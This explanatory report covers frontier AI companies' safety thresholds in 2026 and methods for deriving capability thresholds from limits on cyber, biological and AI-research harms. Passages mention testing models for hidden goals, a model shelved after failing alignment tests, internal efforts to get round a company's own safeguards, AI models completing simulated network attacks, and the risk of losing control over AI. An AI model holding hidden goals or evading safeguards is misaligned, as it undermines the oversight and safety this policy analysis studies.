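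Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that "double" refers to progress, not researchers' productivity, since doubling the work that goes into research need not double the results. In July it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, if progress without AI fell to half its old pace and AI doubled it, overall progress would return to the old pace and Anthropic would be below its threshold. Anthropic made this change because it thinks the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is not a sign of that.

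Anthropic's next risk report, which described the situation as of 15 July, a week after the July revision, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it had, based on METR's public findings.

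No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, so the decision had to depend on judgement. On 10 November Anthropic told American investors, in a stock-market filing that Zinner quotes, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. Including expectations is sensible because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time test scores reflect it, but it also makes the decision harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could speed up other developers.

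This threshold now acts more as a trigger for other measures than as a limit, because crossing it does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, research much stronger security, test its models systematically for hidden goals, and publish the findings. It had also set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to do so, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October. An outside reviewer must examine any risk report on models that cross the threshold if the public version leaves out important information.

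### Decisions that no threshold required

Several of the strictest decisions of 2026 did not follow from a published capability threshold. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The company's policy has no cyber threshold, and *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* describes the decision as a separate judgement. Anthropic later also gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1.

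OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's framework tracks abilities in biology, cyber attack and AI self-improvement, but sets no public pass mark for alignment. The company is trying to make such decisions more systematic. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day as the Reuters report, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

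On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic's policy allows it to pause at any time.

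| Date | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Written biology threshold, not ruled out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Written threshold, applied as a precaution |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Discretion |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra and adds controls | Written cyber threshold, plus a response to the Hugging Face incident |
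| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment standards |
| November 2026 | Anthropic declares its AI research threshold met | Written threshold, based on forecasts |
| November 2026 | Anthropic pauses general releases and delays training | Discretion |

The written thresholds mostly led to safeguards and short delays, while companies kept models off the market at their own discretion. They deserve credit for doing more than their frameworks required. But outsiders could not have predicted those decisions from the published rules, or accused the companies of breaking a promise if they had released the models.

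### Companies that redraw their own lines

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, no longer makes this promise unconditionally. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone.

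Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to the world depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to ask what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

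Anthropic still has two commitments to delay, and both depend on its competitors. If it has or is about to have a model past its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. A pause would set Anthropic back most in that situation, which is arguably also when the public most needs a company to slow down.

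OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The companies are right that one developer pausing alone may achieve little, but every company can use the same argument. If three developers would each pause only when the other two did, none would pause, even if all three preferred a joint pause. Anthropic concludes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

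Critics also object to the change itself. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

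Anthropic's current policy has some protection against quiet changes. The board must approve any revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors. Anthropic must also publish the differences. If the company justifies a risky decision largely by pointing out that rivals' models pose similar dangers, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. These rules slow changes and make them visible, but only people with a formal role at Anthropic can stop them.

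### Low marks and the EU's requirement

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices among its peers would have scored 54%, so the low scores partly reflect companies' failure to adopt practices already in use elsewhere.

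Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated tolerance, a company's choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts, and outsiders have nothing to compare that choice with. The researchers also found phrases such as "may consider" attached to important steps like pausing development.

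The grades measure written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice. SaferAI staff helped write the proposal that the criteria come from, and a company that favoured a different approach would score lower. The study predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the company's 34% is for an earlier version.

Laws now build on these frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly counters this by specifying what a framework must contain. A developer that signs the code must decide in advance what level of each systemic risk is acceptable, and justify the criteria it uses. For the risks the code names, including cyber attack and chemical and biological weapons, these criteria must be measurable levels based on what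 the model can do. At least one level must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company cannot run out of thresholds as its models improve.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. If a risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, the developer must act before going ahead, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

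Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the code. Anthropic covers legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it may have criteria for cyber attack even though its main policy has no cyber threshold. A developer may still change its thresholds under the code, but it must give its reasons to the European Commission, which can ask why a risk it previously considered unacceptable is now acceptable.

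## Deriving a capability threshold from a limit on harm

The EU's code of practice requires developers to decide how much risk they accept and to translate that into capability levels. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that the code asks for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Ziosi and colleagues argue that unless a capability threshold is linked to the likelihood and severity of harm, it is hard to justify the safeguards it triggers or to judge how strict they should be.

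In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a way to derive a capability threshold from a limit on harm. First, a government or company states how much added harm is too much, for example that an AI model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Analysts then build a risk model by tracing the routes from the AI model's abilities to the harm and estimating how likely each route is. Finally, they look for the level of ability at which the estimated harm would reach the limit. That level becomes the working threshold, and developers can test for it directly.

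Deriving thresholds from a limit on harm lets companies measure very different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. A company that sets each threshold by intuition may tolerate far more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. The method also makes companies consider how likely the harm is. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster. This can make a threshold too strict if, for example, the people who would misuse the model cannot get access to it.

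The limit itself is difficult to state. It should be an absolute amount rather than a percentage increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also needs a fixed baseline, like the companies' thresholds for a model's "help". Other industries have no agreed number to copy. In a review that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

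Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk estimates only alongside expert judgement and established principles of safe design, because the estimates are still unreliable. This is partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers and society's weak points. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Koessler and colleagues would give the estimates more weight if the estimates became more reliable.

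### A formula for added harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put this approach into practice and find minimum thresholds that every company could share. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected yearly harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They calculate this with AI and without it, subtract, and add up the differences for all kinds of attack. They then multiply by s, which stands for how widely the company releases the model:

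added harm = s × sum of (N<sub>AI</sub> × P<sub>AI</sub> × h<sub>AI</sub> − N<sub>0</sub> × P<sub>0</sub> × h<sub>0</sub>)

If anyone can use the model online, s is 1. If anyone can download it, s is 2, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. If only vetted customers can use it, s is far below 1.

Suppose a government limits the added harm from one kind of fraud to $50 million a year. Without AI, criminals make 10,000 attempts, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000, for a total of $100 million. With a new model that anyone can use online, they make 12,000 attempts and 3% succeed, so the total rises to $180 million. The model adds $80 million in harm, which is over the limit.

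The government works backwards from the limit on harm to find the capability threshold. Total harm may not exceed $150 million. If all 12,000 attempts succeeded and each caused $500,000 in harm, the total would be $6 billion, so at most 2.5% may succeed. Testers would then need to find the score on some test that corresponds to a 2.5% success rate.

That threshold is very sensitive to the other inputs. If the model led criminals to make 15,000 attempts instead of 12,000, the extra attempts alone would account for the whole $50 million, and any increase in the success rate above 2% would exceed the limit. If the company instead released the original model only to vetted customers, with s at 0.1, the success rate could rise to 10% before harm reached the limit. A capability threshold derived from harm therefore applies only to a particular kind of release.

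### The estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, so a baseline of reported losses would make the problem look much smaller.

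They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from stolen passwords to attacks on a whole country. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a figure they take from state laws on catastrophic risk, exposure would have to be cut to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what public access allows.

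Changing only the baseline moves that target tenfold.

| Yearly cybercrime without AI | Added harm, public access | Added harm, vetted customers only | Exposure that keeps added harm at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $0.06 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | $0.32 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | $0.63 billion | 0.7% |

Public access is above $1 billion in every row, and this is the only result that Anterola and colleagues defend strongly. Vetted access is below $1 billion in every row, but that depends on values of s that they chose without measurements. If vetting and monitoring let through a little over three times as much exposure as assumed, vetted access would also exceed $1 billion at the middle baseline.

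Most of the other inputs are their own estimates too. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the split is not independent evidence about which attacks do the most damage. Their calculation also departs from their formula by counting only the extra attempts that AI makes possible and assuming that existing criminals succeed no more often than before. If existing criminals in the lower- and middle-skill groups had the same success rates as the new ones, the added harm would be about $164 billion.

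Other changes would lower the total. Mythos completed six of ten attacks on a simulated company network, so Anterola and colleagues use a 60% success rate for attacks on large companies. They also estimate this rate by multiplying probabilities for each step of such an attack, which gives 8.4%, and they don't resolve the sevenfold difference. With the lower rate, the total falls to about $52 billion. Anterola and colleagues also ignore AI's benefits to defenders. If better defences cancelled all the added harm from low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

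None of these changes brings the estimated harm from public access close to $1 billion, so the conclusion about public access looks solid. But this also means that the harm model cannot be used to set a capability threshold. By the paper's figures, an AI model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year. Completing two attacks in ten would raise this to $55.9 billion, and six in ten to $67.9 billion. A $1 billion limit would rule out public access in all three cases, so it gives no reason to choose one score over another as the threshold. This happens because about 73% of the estimated harm comes from phishing, fraud and ordinary malicious software, which depend little on whether a model can break into a company's network by itself.

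The $1 billion figure is also a poor match for what the formula measures. California's law uses it for damage from a single incident, while the formula gives a yearly total for millions of crimes. The largest item is about 1.9 million extra account thefts at $10,000 each. Only two of the ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion each time they succeed, and the paper's inputs imply that AI would add one such success about every 380 years. The yearly total is 68 times the limit, even though the same inputs make a single billion-dollar disaster very unlikely.

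The 380-year figure is not very reliable because it is based on the assumption that AI barely helps the most skilled attackers. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. Applied to the yearly total, $1 billion would allow cybercrime to grow by only 0.2%. A regulator that wanted to limit the yearly total would need to choose and defend a separate number.

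### A floor that does not depend on dollars

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of minimum cyber thresholds, or floors, which they did not calculate from these figures. The lowest floor uses the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the whole attack was distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of attempts beforehand and allow 100 million tokens. The token limit matters because models do better with more tokens, and no upper limit to this improvement has appeared yet.

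No model completed the attack before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos in six of ten. This change from no successes to some would still hold if someone halved the estimate of global cybercrime, and a company would find it harder to dispute than a cut-off of, say, 5%. The harm estimate explains why the change matters, but the floor no longer comes from a stated limit on harm, and deriving it from one was the point of the original method.

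The rule also has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt can't decide the result. But a single completed attack always puts the lower end above zero. A model that completes 5% of attacks would then have a 40% chance of crossing the floor in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would solve this, since a model would need three successes in ten attempts, but the choice of 5% would then need its own justification.

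A shared floor would still have removed one inconsistency. In April 2026 OpenAI had a cyber threshold and Anthropic did not, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos would both have crossed the shared floor. After GPT-6 Astra's success on the institute's hardest network, the lowest floor can no longer distinguish between the leading models. The higher floors cover finding new software flaws and breaking into well-defended targets without human help. The paper suggests tests for these but gives no exact pass marks.

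### Why biology yields no number

For biological weapons, the formula uses deaths instead of dollars, but researchers have nothing to check the inputs against. Analysts can compare their estimates of cybercrime with records of real breaches, whereas almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated biological attack in modern times, so nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds.

An attack must get through several stages to succeed, and AI has so far helped more with information than with practical laboratory work. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of getting the information needed and a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work. Perfect help with the information raises the overall chance only from 0.9% to 1%. A high score on a knowledge test may therefore mean little added risk. This is less reassuring if there are several ways to complete the laboratory work, and better automation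 could make that work easier.

The available experiments do not show clearly how much models help. A 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without the AI models of the time. In Anthropic's later trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

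Anterola and colleagues therefore only outline a possible floor. A model might cross that floor if simulations gave at least a 10% chance that it more than doubled an attacker's probability of success, and if its help were concentrated in the stages where most people now fail. Nobody has published suitable estimates for those stages, and experts would have to supply them.

### What expert estimates add

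*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses expert estimates to connect test scores to real attacks. A test can show that an AI model solves a certain security problem, but not how much more often a criminal using that model would succeed. The experts estimate this increase separately for each part of the risk model and for several levels of ability.

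The procedure is meant to limit overconfidence. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study on cyberattacks, experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two extremes. They answered in at least two rounds so that they could discuss their reasons and revise their answers. Researchers can then repeatedly draw random values from the experts' ranges to see how the total harm varies. Anterola and colleagues skipped this step, so their $67.9 billion figure has no range.

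Good estimates take a long time to produce. One attack scenario had ten factors and five levels of ability, so it required 50 sets of estimates from each expert and weeks or months of work. Only one of the nine scenarios in the study had a panel of human experts.

For the others, the researchers asked language models to play the experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, reports promising agreement between such simulated experts and real ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study that found only a moderate correlation between the two. Using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems also risks circularity, particularly if they come to recognise what the estimates are for. Policymakers may trust human experts more even where the models do equally well.

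Expert ranges also cover only the routes to harm in the risk model that the experts see. If analysts leave one out, widening the ranges for the others does not correct the omission. Participants at the workshop noted that many current risk models in effect give lower bounds, because they include only some of the possible scenarios. Such models can still help a company decide which safeguard to strengthen first, but they are badly suited to setting limits. If the scenarios in a model add up to $900 million of harm, a system could appear to meet a $1 billion limit even though the missing scenarios would take the total above it.

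### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

Test results, crime reports and expert opinion are also awkward to combine in a single formula. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes combining them with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain fact, such as how well a model writes phishing messages. Arrows show which facts affect others, and a table of probabilities gives the strength of each effect.

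Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model writes phishing messages as well as an expert. They put the chance of a sharp rise in successful phishing at 60% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance of a sharp rise is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. If a test then shows that the model does write that well, the chance rises to 60%, and a regulator that had set a trigger at 50% would have to act.

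The network also works in reverse. If phishing rose sharply before anyone had tested the model, the probability that the model writes like an expert would rise from 30% to 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%. Analysts can also change one input at a time to find which affects the result most, and so which ability to test most carefully or which defence to improve.

Analysts weight expert opinion by treating it as a certain amount of data. If they treat an expert's estimate of 30% as equal to 20 observations, it counts as six cases out of 20. If they then observe 15 cases out of 30, the combined estimate is 21 out of 50, or 42%. The expert's estimate has less influence as evidence accumulates, whereas a fixed capability threshold stays the same until somebody revises it.

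The white paper uses phishing as its example partly because data exist. In one experiment it cites, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. An industry group counted about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020. The network would need to know how much AI contributed to that increase, which the count does not show.

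Large networks are hard to fill in because a yes-or-no node that depends on ten other yes-or-no nodes needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts may have little basis for most of them. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who adapt to each other. The white paper proposes no definitive threshold and leaves it to society to decide what counts as "intolerable", so somebody would still have to choose the 50% trigger in the phishing example.

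### A threshold on the pace of AI research

Neither approach works well yet for AI that automates AI research. Such automation has no precedent and no single route to harm, since faster progress could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI all more likely. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold on the rate of progress. A company would cross it if AI progress was at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

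They derived this from the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's threshold refers to about five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's, in the April 2026 version they used, refers to double the earlier pace, which they take to mean for one year. Doubling the pace for 12 months produces (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress, and five times the pace for three months produces the same amount, (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months. They chose five times the pace for three months as the minimum that all the companies had already implicitly accepted.

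To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. If a company's best score rises from C<sub>1</sub> at time t<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>2</sub> at time t<sub>2</sub>, at least three months later, and r<sub>0</sub> is the earlier rate, the company crosses the threshold when

(C<sub>2</sub> − C<sub>1</sub>) / (t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>) ≥ 5 × r<sub>0</sub>

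Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Its earlier models had improved by about 16.4 points a year, so the new rate was about 2.7 times the old one, well below five times.

The two companies' thresholds match only if progress runs at exactly these speeds and for these periods. If progress ran at four times the old pace for a year, it would produce 36 months of extra progress, three times what either threshold requires, but would never cross the proposed line. A threshold on the total amount of extra progress would cover this case.

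Companies could also avoid the threshold by delaying a release. A gain of 25 points in 100 days is 5.6 times Anthropic's earlier rate, but waiting another 20 days would lower the figure to 4.6. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the date a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know that date.

The result also depends on which tests go into the score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which allows models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. The earlier rate must also come from a fixed period, because a baseline that rose with progress could hide a steady acceleration.

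Faster progress may also come from more computing power rather than automated research. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for other causes but think a sharp acceleration could justify more safeguards whatever its source, since society would have less time to prepare for each new model. A model's contribution to research appears only in the scores of later models, so their test gives a later warning than Anthropic's, which also counts expected progress.
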